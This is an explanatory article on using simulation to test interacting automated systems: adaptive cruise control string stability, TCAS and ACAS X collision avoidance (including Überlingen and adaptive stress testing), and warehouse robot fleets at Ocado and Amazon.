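An unstable line of cars can still shrink some disturbances. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, fitted the same type of model to a 2015 electric car and found it unstable as well, but some disturbances shrank in simulated lines of moderate size. This fits the formula, in which swings grow only if they are slower than a certain rate. A tester who jabbed the brakes every ten seconds could therefore see each disturbance shrink and wrongly conclude that the line was stable.

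### Ten cars in Hungary

*Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger test that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in October 2019. Ten petrol, hybrid and electric cars from seven brands followed a leader at 30 to 60 km/h on two tracks at the ZalaZONE proving ground. The researchers changed the order of the cars and their gap settings. They measured directly how much each slowdown had grown or shrunk by the end of the line, rather than fitting a model.

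| Track | Gap setting | Typical effect on a slowdown between the first follower and the last |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat circle | Short | More than doubled |
| Nearly flat circle | Medium | Stayed about the same |
| Nearly flat circle | Long | Fell to about half |
| Hilly course with bends | Short | Grew even more than on the flat |
| Hilly course with bends | Long | Grew, mostly over the first few cars |

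The long setting worked on flat road partly because its time gaps were very long. At 30 km/h, some cars kept gaps of more than four seconds, about twice what Gunter and colleagues found at higher speeds. Longer gaps help because the sum in the stability condition rises with the time gap, T.

On the hilly course, the leader held a constant speed and never braked deliberately, so the slowdowns came from the road. At one point where a descent turned into a climb, the first follower slowed only to 26 km/h, but with short gaps the last car slowed to almost 10 km/h. Slopes affect every car directly, as well as through the car ahead, so they can strengthen a disturbance as it passes down the line. Ciuffo and colleagues note that most traffic simulations used to estimate the effects of cruise control do not explicitly include slopes or bends. An earlier Joint Research Centre test by Makridis, Mattas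 and colleagues (2020) had already found instability from slight changes in slope.

The short setting also lost much of its advantage in road capacity. It carried around 2,000 cars an hour in steady traffic, but after one 20 km/h slowdown, the flow was about 400 cars an hour lower while the cars sped up than while they slowed down. This made it no better than the medium setting. The last car in the short-gap lines needed 35 to 71 percent more energy at the wheels than the leader. In several runs, a driver or the automatic emergency brake intervened, although Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that some of these interventions may have been overcautious.

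One car, a Toyota RAV4, seemed to damp disturbances in every condition, possibly because of its place in the line. The researchers wanted more tests before drawing a conclusion. If the result holds up, it would show that a manufacturer can already sell a system that helps traffic. No law required such a system, because regulators treat adaptive cruise control as a comfort feature that the driver supervises.

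Other tests have also found instability. *AA4CC team experimented with several commercial cars with adaptive cruise control systems* (Czech Technical University, 2019) describes one in which volunteers drove their own cars up and down a two-kilometre taxiway. *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024) reports that current cars may fail even a simpler test of stability than this one.

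Motoring Research's *Adaptive cruise control could kill the phantom traffic jam* reports the main opposing result. Ford and Vanderbilt University compared drivers with and without the technology on a closed course and concluded that it could reduce jams. Both findings can be true because a system can amplify waves, but less than people do, a possibility Gunter and colleagues accept. The comparison with people is the relevant one for a city deciding whether to welcome the technology, but a line made up entirely of unstable cars will still produce waves.

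### Delays and limits that the simple model leaves out

The condition aT² + 2bT ≥ 2 applies to a car that measures the gap and the speed of the car ahead without delay. Real sensors take time to measure and filter, and Gunter and colleagues fitted delays of 0.15 to 0.99 seconds. For slow swings in speed, a delay of τ seconds reduces the left-hand side by 2(aT + b)τ. In the example, a half-second delay lowers the left-hand side from 1.125 to 0.675, and the worst-case growth of a swing rises from 8 to 18 percent per car.

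This is what happens when the leader's speed swings by 5 km/h at the worst rate for each case:

| Follower | Swing with no delay | Swing with a half-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5.4 km/h | 5.9 km/h |
| 3rd | 6.3 km/h | 8.2 km/h |
| 7th | 8.5 km/h | 15.8 km/h |
| 10th | 10.6 km/h | 25.9 km/h |

The delay changes the first follower's swing in speed by half a kilometre per hour, which is easy to miss among the effects of bumps and gusts, but it more than doubles the swing of the tenth. A developer could therefore tune a simulation to match one follower closely and still be badly wrong about the tenth.

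Gunter and colleagues had a similar problem, even though their model included a delay. When they simulated the eight-car test using values from two-car tests, the last car slowed only to about 33 mph, while the real one fell below 25 mph. The simulation correctly predicted that the disturbance would grow, but it underestimated the growth and did not capture the moment when the cruise control switched itself off.

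Part of the reason may be that the model assumes cars speed up and slow down symmetrically, which real cars do not. One of the seven, a hybrid, braked very well but accelerated only modestly, and the model's error for its gap reached 9.5 metres in the test with sudden dips. The cruise control's acceleration command also passes through another layer of control before it reaches the engine and brakes. *Significance of Low-level Controller for String Stability under Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) is about how that layer affects stability.

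### The trial near Nashville

In November 2022, a consortium of universities and carmakers tried to smooth rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville with 100 specially controlled cars. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the preparation, which relied heavily on simulation.

The team first recorded 8.8 hours of driving on the same road. In the simulator, a lead car replayed one of these recordings, a controlled car followed it, and simulated human drivers followed the controlled car, with settings that made waves grow. The lead car was therefore a log replay, while the rest of the simulation was closed-loop. Mixing the two is reasonable here because drivers in a single lane react mostly to the car ahead and very little to the one behind. It would be a poor choice for the two robots in the hospital corridor, which have to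 react to each other.

The simulator modeled a single lane, which made it fast, at 2,000 steps a second, but left out drivers who change lanes to fill a gap. The team imitated some of the effect of lane changes with a separate bottleneck scenario, in which cars slowed as the road became crowded. It also simulated stop-and-go waves and free-flowing traffic. The final designs were two versions of a central speed planner and 12 of the controller in the car. The team compared their fuel use, traffic flow and average speed before choosing a pair. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) covers the development of the learned controllers, one of which the team chose.

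A free-standing simulation might have ignored some limits of the real cars. The team could not command acceleration directly on 97 of the 100 cars. Instead, a small computer imitated presses of the steering-wheel buttons to change the set speed or choose among three gaps of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. The team modelled the cars' own cruise control and trained the controller to work through it. Traffic data from an outside supplier arrived about three minutes late, so the speed planner also had to correct for the delay.

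The organisers worked out that 100 cars circling on one route would probably create a queue at an exit, which could spill back onto the motorway, so they split the fleet between two overlapping routes.

On 16 November, the controllers were switched on for 38 percent of the time. The figure rose to 78 percent the next day because drivers were more comfortable with the system and the data link was more reliable. The results were modest. The cars did not completely smooth out the waves on either day, and Lee and colleagues had not expected them to. They describe one wave that shrank as it met two cars with active controllers, grew as it passed four with inactive ones, and shrank again at the next active group. They rightly call this an anecdote, because waves grow and shrink for many reasons and nobody could rerun the same rush hour without the cars.

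*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a case from the same trial in more detail, in which one car with its own controller dissipated a stop-and-go wave in open traffic. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*, the project's public summary, says the experiment demonstrated that automated cars making up about 5 percent of traffic can smooth waves and save fuel for everyone. The published results from the full fleet support only a weaker claim, that the cars probably helped in places. A later study, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026), examines how much such smoothing could save, not how much the 100 cars did save.

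### How many cars a test needs

Simulating more cars is more useful for finding this kind of failure than simulating more hours. In the example, a thousand hours with one follower would repeatedly show the same 8 percent growth. A few minutes with ten followers would show a disturbance doubling, provided the leader changed speed slowly enough. Longer runs help when they introduce new conditions, such as hills, or when the road is a ring.

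Testers need fewer cars if they know what to measure. Gunter and colleagues detected the instability with one follower by fitting a model and calculating how a line of cars would behave. Simulation works here because the mechanism is known: each car reacts to the one ahead, so the growth of a disturbance multiplies from car to car. The eight-car test was still useful because it showed that disturbances grew faster than the model predicted.

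Mixed traffic is harder to simulate because the order of the vehicles matters and people do not follow a fixed formula. *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (2025) accounts for order by simulating 100 vehicles for 20 minutes, 100 times, with the vehicle types shuffled at random. The runs total only 33 hours of simulated traffic, but each has a line long enough for waves to grow. The human drivers are still models, however. If *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) is right that people's changing behaviour calms traffic, simulated drivers who never vary could produce waves that real drivers would not.

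One way around this is to put real people in the simulation. *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026) combined physical vehicles, virtual vehicles and human drivers in a single line. The automated cars used cooperative cruise control, in which cars also exchange data by radio. They damped the waves, as they had in earlier road tests, but when half the vehicles were automated, rear-end collisions still happened elsewhere in the line. Every collision involved at least one virtual vehicle, so nothing was damaged. Those runs would have passed a test that measured only the size of the waves.

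## Collision avoidance systems on aircraft and drones

When two airliners are on course to collide, their Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS) exchange radio messages to coordinate which aircraft should climb and which should descend. Ordinary adaptive cruise control, by contrast, reacts to the car ahead without exchanging messages with it. US rules have required TCAS on airliners with more than 30 seats since the end of 1993. Its developers test each version by simulating encounters between aircraft, now millions of them.

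### How two aircraft settle who climbs

A booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains how TCAS works. The system sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance and usually its altitude. It divides the distance by the closing speed to calculate the time left before a possible collision. When that time becomes short, TCAS first alerts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". TCAS never advises a turn. Pilots should respond within five seconds, normally by climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute.

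Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly before the other. If its TCAS selects a climb, it sends a message every second that restricts the other aircraft to descending. Occasionally both aircraft select a climb at the same moment, and the one with the higher transponder address then switches to a descent. No two transponders share an address, so this rule always breaks the tie. The two robots in the hospital corridor ran identical software and had no such difference between them.

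### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Learmount, a journalist at FlightGlobal, reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders and the air traffic control tapes. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly, and they began descending within seven seconds. TCAS then issued an advisory to climb. The crew kept descending, and seven seconds later the controller repeated his instruction, which may have confirmed their decision. They also ignored a later advisory to climb faster. The 757's crew had immediately followed their own advisory to descend.

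The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly, since they gave one crew an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. The controller's instruction would also have moved the aircraft apart if the 757 had stayed level. The combination of TCAS and controller instructions put the aircraft on a collision course, because TCAS works independently of air traffic control and does not account for what a controller has said.

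According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the German investigators criticised the Swiss air traffic control company and found the international rules on responding to advisories ambiguous. Another FlightGlobal article quotes their view that the design of TCAS leaves pilots no procedure after an advisory except to follow it. The FAA booklet now states plainly that pilots should follow an advisory if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. A simulation of two TCAS units could have revealed this problem only if it also included a controller and a pilot who might obey either the controller or the advisory.

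### The flaw in reversing advice

Version 7 of TCAS, the standard version at the time, had a safeguard against a pilot flying the wrong way. It could reverse its initial advisories to both aircraft. If one aircraft was descending when it should have been climbing, TCAS could change the other's advisory from descend to climb.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US government-funded research centre, evaluated version 7 in about two million simulated meetings between TCAS aircraft (Chludzinski, 1999). One of the main goals was to study the new reversals. Version 7 nevertheless entered service with a serious flaw in these reversals.

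European analysts noticed the problem before the Überlingen accident. The *SIR Final Report* (2004) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, dates the first draft of a correction to 2000. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, reports that EUROCONTROL then looked for the predicted problem in recorded flights from 2001 to 2005 and found it. There were 12 known incidents in total, with eight in Europe, three in the United States and one in Japan. Zeitlin and colleagues think a reversal might have prevented both the Überlingen accident and a near-collision in Japan in 2001.

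The flaw was that Version 7 predicted whether its advice would work as if the aircraft's own pilot were following it, and kept the original advice for as long as that prediction was favorable. If a pilot had received a climb advisory but was descending, the computer still based its prediction on a climb. Version 7 also allowed a reversal only if the two aircraft were more than a minimum vertical distance apart. Two aircraft descending side by side might never meet that condition, although they most needed a reversal.

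Version 7.1 corrects both problems. It compares the aircraft's actual vertical speed with the advice, and if the pilot is not complying, it uses the actual speed for its predictions. It also relaxes the minimum distance. A separate change replaced the spoken advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because pilots had occasionally adjusted their vertical speed in the wrong direction.

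To judge how urgent the correction was, European analysts started with two events at one large airline over 14 months, or about 420,000 flight hours. From that rate of 4.7 events per million flight hours, they estimated one collision over Europe about every four years. With only two events, the 95 percent confidence range for the rate is wide, from 0.57 to 17 per million hours. MIT Lincoln Laboratory also argued in a white paper that the European method overstated the chance of such an event becoming a near-collision. Still, even the lowest rate in the confidence range implies about seven events a year in Europe.

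### What the risk ratio measures

Real collisions are too rare to count, so testers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Zeitlin and colleagues put the chance that one of these is an actual collision at about one in ten. Testers simulate the same set of meetings with and without the system, then calculate

risk ratio = near-collisions with the system ÷ near-collisions without it

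Suppose a set of encounters produces 1,000 near-collisions when no aircraft has TCAS. With TCAS, 30 of those still happen, and 20 new ones occur in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely. The risk ratio is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5 percent. Testers call the 30 unresolved and the 20 induced. The induced ones matter most to a joint test because they arise from how the two aircraft, their systems and their pilots react to one another. Testers have to report them separately because the ratio combines both kinds.

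Zeitlin and colleagues give these risk ratios for meetings between two TCAS aircraft, using three statistical models of air traffic. ICAO is the United Nations aviation agency.

| Traffic model | Both pilots follow the advice: version 7 | Corrected | Only one pilot does: version 7 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Europe | 2.0% | 2.0% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
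| ICAO | 1.0% | 1.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% |

The flaw appears only when one simulated pilot ignores the advice. When both pilots followed it, the flaw did not appear, even in runs of at least a million encounters each. Real pilots often do something similar to ignoring the advice. In recordings from the airspace around Boston, most pilots did not respond promptly and correctly, and a relatively high percentage moved in the direction opposite to the one advised.

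When all pilots follow the advice, the corrected version is very slightly worse than the old one. Zeitlin and colleagues estimate that the corrected version does better when compliance is below about 99 percent, as it clearly is in practice. They also tested pairs in which only one aircraft had the correction. When one pilot ignored the advice, the results fell between those for two old systems and two corrected ones, so airlines could upgrade one aircraft at a time.

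The absolute figures are less reliable than the comparison between results with and without the correction. For the ICAO model with one unresponsive pilot, Lincoln Laboratory obtained a version 7 risk ratio of 42.2 percent, while a European team using the same model obtained 11.0 percent. Zeitlin and colleagues do not explain the gap. But both teams found that the correction reduced the risk, and separate tests on encounters chosen to trigger the flaw showed the same.

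### Building millions of meetings from radar recordings

The traffic models in the table are encounter models, which are statistical models that testers use to generate realistic encounters between aircraft. Lincoln Laboratory's main model represents traffic as a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables. One table might give the chance of each climb rate at a given altitude. To generate an encounter, a computer draws a value from each table in turn and builds two flight paths that match those values.

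EUROCONTROL adapted this model to test ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, a new family of systems that is to replace TCAS. ACAS X gives pilots the same kinds of advice as TCAS, but its developers derived its decision rules in a completely different way, using computer optimisation. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes the method and results.

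The analysts started with more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data. These contained about 1.6 million encounters that might have set off a safety alert, but far too few with a serious risk of collision. They therefore measured the statistical features of the 22,876 most relevant encounters and generated new encounters that shared those features and in which the aircraft always passed within 500 feet of each other horizontally. This works because TCAS and ACAS Xa advise only changes in altitude, which hardly affect the horizontal distance.

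Some of the recorded aircraft had been following TCAS advice. If the analysts had left those manoeuvres in, they would have been testing the new system against reactions to the old one, which is the basic weakness of log replay. They removed the effect of that advice wherever a recorded message showed that TCAS had issued an advisory.

They generated nine million meetings, equivalent to the close encounters in about 30 billion hours of flying. Each lasts about 70 seconds, so together they add up to about 20 years. Simulating the meetings with different systems, pilot responses and sensor conditions, about 140 million combinations in all, took three months on cloud computers.

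### Every pairing of old, new and none

Airlines will replace TCAS gradually, so ACAS Xa has to work with aircraft that carry ACAS Xa, TCAS or nothing at all. EUROCONTROL simulated all three pairings:

| Meeting | Result |
|---|---|
| Identical systems, or one system against none, combined | Risk ratio of 3.7–4.2% for ACAS Xa and 4.9% for TCAS |
| Two aircraft with the same system | Under 0.2% for both ACAS Xa and TCAS |
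| ACAS Xa against TCAS | Under 0.25%, with no significant overall difference from two TCAS aircraft in most conditions |
| Two systems, but one pilot ignores the advice | Up to 47% less risk with ACAS Xa than with TCAS |

Nearly all the remaining risk comes from encounters with aircraft that have no collision avoidance system. Without collision avoidance, the weighted set had 3,835 near-collisions, about 2,280 of them between aircraft that would carry a system. With either TCAS or ACAS Xa, only about four of those 2,280 remained. The risk ratio for the rest of the set was therefore roughly 12 percent for TCAS and 9 to 10 percent for ACAS Xa.

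ACAS Xa also issued about 60 percent fewer advisories, which matters for safety because pilots may start to ignore a system that often interrupts them unnecessarily. But in the real radar data, ACAS Xa gave no corrective advice in 13 of 86 very close encounters, compared with two for TCAS. EUROCONTROL's simulations suggest that these omissions add little collision risk.

EUROCONTROL looked for conditions in which the new system, ACAS Xa, performed worse than TCAS. It found that ACAS Xa induced more near-collisions between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. In several of the worst cases, two aircraft were climbing or descending in the same direction, and ACAS Xa advised a levelling-off that made them cross in altitude. The analysts simulated 6.6 million encounters in this altitude band, compared with 600,000 in each of the others. With only 600,000,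 they would probably have missed the difference. They still recommended accepting ACAS Xa, because the added risk was about a tenth of the overall benefit.

US tests had similar results. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) lists results from three sets of simulated aircraft encounters. ACAS Xa had 20 percent fewer near-collisions than TCAS in a set of six million, 17 percent fewer in a set of 75 million, and 54 percent fewer in a set of 100,000 that concentrated on Überlingen-type encounters.

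### Searching for the likeliest collision

Drawing meetings at random is a good way to estimate risk, but it finds failures slowly because they are rare. In the set of six million, ACAS Xa had a near-collision in fewer than two of every 10,000 meetings. Lee and colleagues instead used adaptive stress testing, in which a learning algorithm searches for the most likely way to reach a failure.

They applied it to prototypes of ACAS Xa while the FAA was still developing the system. The simulator uses random numbers to decide how each pilot flies from second to second when there is no advisory. The algorithm chooses those numbers and receives a score for each run:

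- If the run ends in a near-collision, it receives a large reward.
- If not, it loses points in proportion to how far apart the aircraft were at their closest.
- At every step, it loses points for unlikely manoeuvres, based on the logarithm of their probability.

A manoeuvre with a 1 in 100 chance loses twice as many points as one with a 1 in 10 chance. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in a near-collision, the most likely one scores highest. The algorithm makes 2,000 attempts from each starting position and concentrates on the choices that have scored well so far. It doesn't need access to the software's internal workings, which was useful because the FAA supplied ACAS Xa as a compiled program.

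The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft. This is not an estimate of the rate in real encounters, because the algorithm was trying to cause near-collisions and many of them needed extremely rare manoeuvres. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between the advisory and the pilot's response, so an aircraft that was above the other when it received a climb advisory was below it by the time the pilot began to climb.

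With three aircraft, the search succeeded from 25 of 100 starting positions and exposed a problem that cannot occur with two. The systems coordinate in pairs, and each pair settles which aircraft goes above the other. Usually, one aircraft goes above the other two, one goes below, and the third stays level. But the pairs can also settle on A above B, B above C and C above A. Each aircraft then has instructions to go both up and down, so all three receive the same vertical speed and continue towards one another. Two of the eight ways to settle three pairs are circular like this. As at the four-way stop, a rule that is sensible for each pair can leave the group without a solution. The developers already knew about the problem, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it.

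EUROCONTROL ran no simulations with three aircraft, because it had too few European recordings to build a reliable model. It relied instead on US tests, in which ACAS Xa did better than TCAS. Simultaneous advisories against two aircraft make up less than 1 percent of all advisories. The lack of European simulations is therefore a fairly small gap for airliners today, but it would matter more in crowded airspace.

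Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side to find encounters that led to a near-collision with one system but not the other. They kept the ten best-scoring paths from each of 2,700 starting positions. Of the 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a near-collision with ACAS Xa but not TCAS. When they reversed the roles of the systems, 39 paths did so with TCAS but not ACAS Xa. Some of the ACAS Xa failures reflect a trade-off, since its later alerts avoid unnecessary interruptions but leave less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending very fast.

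One of the TCAS failures is an oscillation. Two aircraft approach nearly head on at the same altitude, and TCAS issues its advice just as they cross. By the time the pilots respond, the advice brings the aircraft closer together. TCAS reverses the advice, but the aircraft cross again before the pilots can react, and a third crossing ends in a near-collision. The pilots' delayed response turns corrections that would otherwise help into a repeating error, as sensor delay does in a line of cars.

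A search like this can find only the failures that its simulator allows. Lee and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and pilots who followed every advisory fully after a fixed delay. The pilots could fly the wrong way during the delay, but they could not keep ignoring the advice as the Tupolev's crew did at Überlingen, so a longer search would not have found that kind of collision. Even when the algorithm finds no failure, one may still exist.

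### Helicopters near airports

According to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, the ACAS X family also includes Xr for helicopters, Xu for large drones and sXu for small ones. The helicopter version drew attention after a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington on 29 January 2025. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the jet's TCAS worked as designed but gave no resolution advisory, because it does not issue them at such low altitudes. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system. Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that ACAS Xa and Xr could have significantly reduced the risk. Niles, in *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops*, reports their finding that Xr would have given the jet's crew about eight seconds to react instead of about one.

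The NTSB's *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) states that ACAS Xa could issue advisories below its present altitude limit. A bill summarised by the House Armed Services Committee would require the FAA to evaluate this. Re-creating one accident cannot settle whether the limit should be lowered, because a lower limit would also apply to thousands of ordinary landings, where unnecessary advice to climb could create new conflicts.

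The helicopter version is still going through standardisation. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) describes NASA flight tests with two crewed helicopters, which finished in October 2023. EUROCAE, which writes European aviation equipment standards, invited comments on a draft standard until 4 May 2026 (*Open Consultation for ED-354*, 2026). It also plans a standard for how collision avoidance systems of different designs should work together, which will become more important as the number of possible pairings grows.

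### Why drones need new models

The version for large drones is further along. EUROCAE published its standard in December 2020. Unmanned Airspace reports that FAA equipment standards effective from 26 February 2026 include a class of radar designed to support it. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-355* (June 2026) covers a draft standard for sensors that both large drones and helicopters could use.

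Testing these systems is harder because an encounter model describes only the traffic that its developers recorded. Lincoln Laboratory's main model, described in Kochenderfer (2008), covers only encounters in which both aircraft have transponders and a controller would probably step in beforehand. Encounters with aircraft that lack a transponder need a separate model. According to Airspace Encounter Models, the project that now maintains these models, drones fly lower than the aircraft in the earlier ones and deal with different service providers. The project has added models of low-altitude traffic and of drones.

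Even airliner traffic changes enough to make a traffic model outdated. EUROCONTROL replaced its older models partly because aircraft now fly higher, descend at more varied speeds and follow less predictable routes. Its new model uses data mostly from 2015 and 2016 and doesn't explicitly represent future traffic, so EUROCONTROL recommends monitoring ACAS Xa in service. The problem is harder for developers working with delivery drones, because they need a traffic model before the drones fly in large numbers, when there is little traffic to record.

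Some of the methods will also need to change. Large drones can receive advice to turn, so testers cannot fix the horizontal distance in advance as EUROCONTROL did. Drone traffic could also be denser than TCAS was designed to handle. The FAA booklet gives the limit as 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, the highest density the system's designers expected over the following 20 years. A single delivery company with 30 drones over a medium-sized town would exceed that, and encounters between three or more aircraft could become routine.

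Delivery companies sharing the same airspace could also affect one another even if their drones never come close. For example, if two companies' planning programs both avoid busy routes, their drones could switch back and forth between a northern and a southern route, like the robots that crowd from aisle to aisle. They would waste battery charge and arrive late. A 70-second encounter would start too late to show this. A joint test would have to run both companies' real planning software in closed-loop simulation for hours of deliveries, with the collision avoidance systems switched on in case the planning fails.

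## Robots sharing warehouses and hospitals

At Ocado's and Amazon's warehouses, one company's software directs every robot. In a hospital that uses robots from several makers, each maker's software controls only its own machines, just as delivery companies sharing airspace each control only their own drones. The robots do similar work in both places, but the warehouse operator can test the whole system much more thoroughly.

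### One planner for every robot

The British online grocer Ocado stores goods in bins stacked up to 21 deep under a grid of rails. Robots drive along the rails, pull up bins and carry them to packing stations. According to Ingenia's *Hives of activity*, Ocado's warehouse at Erith in south-east London has two grids, each with more than 1,700 identical robots. They pass one another at eight metres per second with less than a centimetre to spare. Paul Clarke, then Ocado's chief technology officer, told Ingenia that the warehouse could never move enough goods if each robot found its own way around the others.

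A central planner chooses the robots' routes. In one standard method, prioritised planning, it plans one robot's route at a time. The first robot gets its shortest route, and the planner records which square it will occupy at each second. The second gets the shortest route that avoids those squares at those seconds, even if it has to wait or go round. Each later robot has to avoid all the earlier ones, so the last may get a very long route or none at all.

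Real robots don't follow a timetable exactly, so Ocado's controller also gives each robot clearance before it moves to a new position. When a robot leaves a square, it reports that the square is free. The controller contacts every robot ten times a second, but a robot moving at eight metres per second still travels 80 centimetres between messages.

Clearance is meant to prevent collisions, but it does not prevent deadlock. Suppose four robots fill a two-by-two block of squares, and each needs the next square clockwise. None can get clearance because every square is occupied. A planner that looks ahead would not send all four there at once, but if one robot is late, the squares may fill in a different order than planned.

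### How congestion grows

*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon researchers, describes similar problems. It represents a warehouse floor as a network of places joined by permitted moves, with a central coordinator assigning jobs. It reports that congestion, deadlocks and traffic waves emerge when hundreds of robots share a floor. The causes depend on the type of floor. Stored shelves leave little room to move on floors where robots carry shelves, while a rush of parcels for one drop-off point can cause a jam where robots sort parcels.

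The researchers measure congestion as the share of travel time that robots lose to one another:

delay = (actual time − time if robots could pass through one another) ÷ actual time

A robot loses 20 percent of its time if a trip takes 60 seconds when it would take 48 without delays. Suppose robots on a floor lose 10 percent of their time when there are 40 of them, 20 percent when there are 50 and 35 percent when there are 60. The three fleets then do the work of 36, 40 and 39 unhindered robots. The last ten robots reduce the total, although each of them works correctly. To find the fleet size beyond which more robots reduce the total, an operator has to simulate the floor at several fleet sizes before buying the robots.

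### Amazon's models of robot traffic

DeepFleet is a set of four AI models trained on recordings of Amazon's robots to predict how a fleet will move. The researchers tested the models on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors left out of training, comparing each model's predictions for the next 60 seconds with what the robots actually did.

| Model | What it uses to predict movement | Training data (robot-hours) | Average position error | Error in congestion delay |
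|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot's nearest neighbours and surroundings | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Graph-floor | The floor as a network of places | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot's history and the whole floor | 0.7 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The floor as a grid of pixels | 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |

The congestion errors are percentages of the true value. If robots lost 20 percent of their time to congestion, an error of 3.4 percent would put the prediction at about 19.3 or 20.7 percent, while the image-floor model's error would put it at about 57 percent. The robot-centric model predicted congestion best, even though it placed robots almost nine metres from their true positions on average. For planning a floor, predicting the amount of congestion correctly matters more than predicting each robot's exact position.

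The robot-centric model uses data on only the 30 robots nearest to each one, yet it predicted congestion better than models that cover the whole floor. This suggests that local interactions account for most of the congestion, at least over a minute. But the models also differed greatly in size and training data, which the researchers acknowledge makes direct comparison difficult.

A model trained on recordings also reproduces the effects of the rules in force when they were made. If Amazon changed its coordinator's rules, the simulated robots might keep moving as they did under the old rules. EUROCONTROL had a similar problem with radar recordings in which pilots were already following collision-avoidance advice from TCAS.

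Amazon announced DeepFleet along with its millionth robot and said DeepFleet would improve the fleet's travel time by 10 percent. The results in *DeepFleet* measure only how well the models predict traffic, so they do not test that claim.

### How Ocado simulates a floor before changing it

Ocado built its first simulation in 2009, for an older warehouse with conveyors, and later designed the grid system in simulation from the start. Ocado Group's *From virtual models to real-world performance* (2025) describes a tool called Production Replay, which loads the previous day's orders, deliveries and staffing into the simulation. It repeats the demand on the warehouse, which makes it different from log replay despite its name. Ocado can then compare the simulated day with the real one, and a large difference would mean that the model is wrong somewhere.

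The company used simulation in the same way when it added robotic arms that pick groceries on top of the grid. An arm saves labour but takes up space, and robots have to queue to bring it bins. In *A Product Digital Twin* (Backhouse, 2025), an Ocado engineer explains that the team began with a rough model, using placeholder figures for parts that did not yet exist. The model showed that the arms could work fast enough without causing too much congestion. The team replaced the placeholders as the design developed. The arms now pick more than a million items a week.

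The simulation can include the production control code, which makes it software-in-the-loop testing for a whole building. Andy Ingram-Tedd, an executive in Ocado's automation business, said in Robotics 24/7's *More than the grid* (2025) that the same software runs the simulation and the real site. According to Ocado Group's *Ocado's digital twins and simulations* (2025), the company simulated the equivalent of 270 years of warehouse operation in 12 months.

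These accounts come from Ocado, which sells the system. They give no figures for how closely the simulations matched the real warehouses, or for the problems that appeared only later.

### The fire at Erith

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at Erith and started a fire that injured nobody. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records that about 800 staff had left the building before firefighters arrived. The brigade sent 15 engines and around 100 firefighters, and needed more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control.

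Ocado Group reported in its *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) that less than 1 percent of the grid was damaged and that the site had been operating again since 18 July. Despite the limited damage, The Grocer reported that Ocado cancelled thousands of orders or moved them to other warehouses.

Press reports differ on the number of robots. Some give more than 1,000, while PCMag's *Robots Collide, Causing Fire at Online-Only Grocer in UK* (2021) gives over 3,000. Ingenia's figures from the year before were two grids with more than 1,700 robots each, or over 3,400 on the site, so the lower number may describe only one grid.

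Ocado's statement confirms that the collision caused the fire, but does not explain why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire. The fire brigade's notice says only that the cause was under investigation. PCMag suggested a software or sensor problem but gave no evidence for either. Ocado was more open about an earlier fire at its Andover warehouse in 2019. According to Logistics Manager's *Ocado fire caused by battery charger fault*, the company, its insurers and the local fire service jointly investigated that fire and traced it to a charger.

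Ten months before the collision, Ingenia had reported that the clearance system ensured robots would not collide, even if one broke down. That protection failed at Erith. The cause could have been an interaction that would not appear in any robot alone, or a fault in one robot that then affected two others. Without knowing the cause, people outside the investigation cannot treat Erith as strong evidence for either explanation, or tell whether a better simulation would have predicted the collision.

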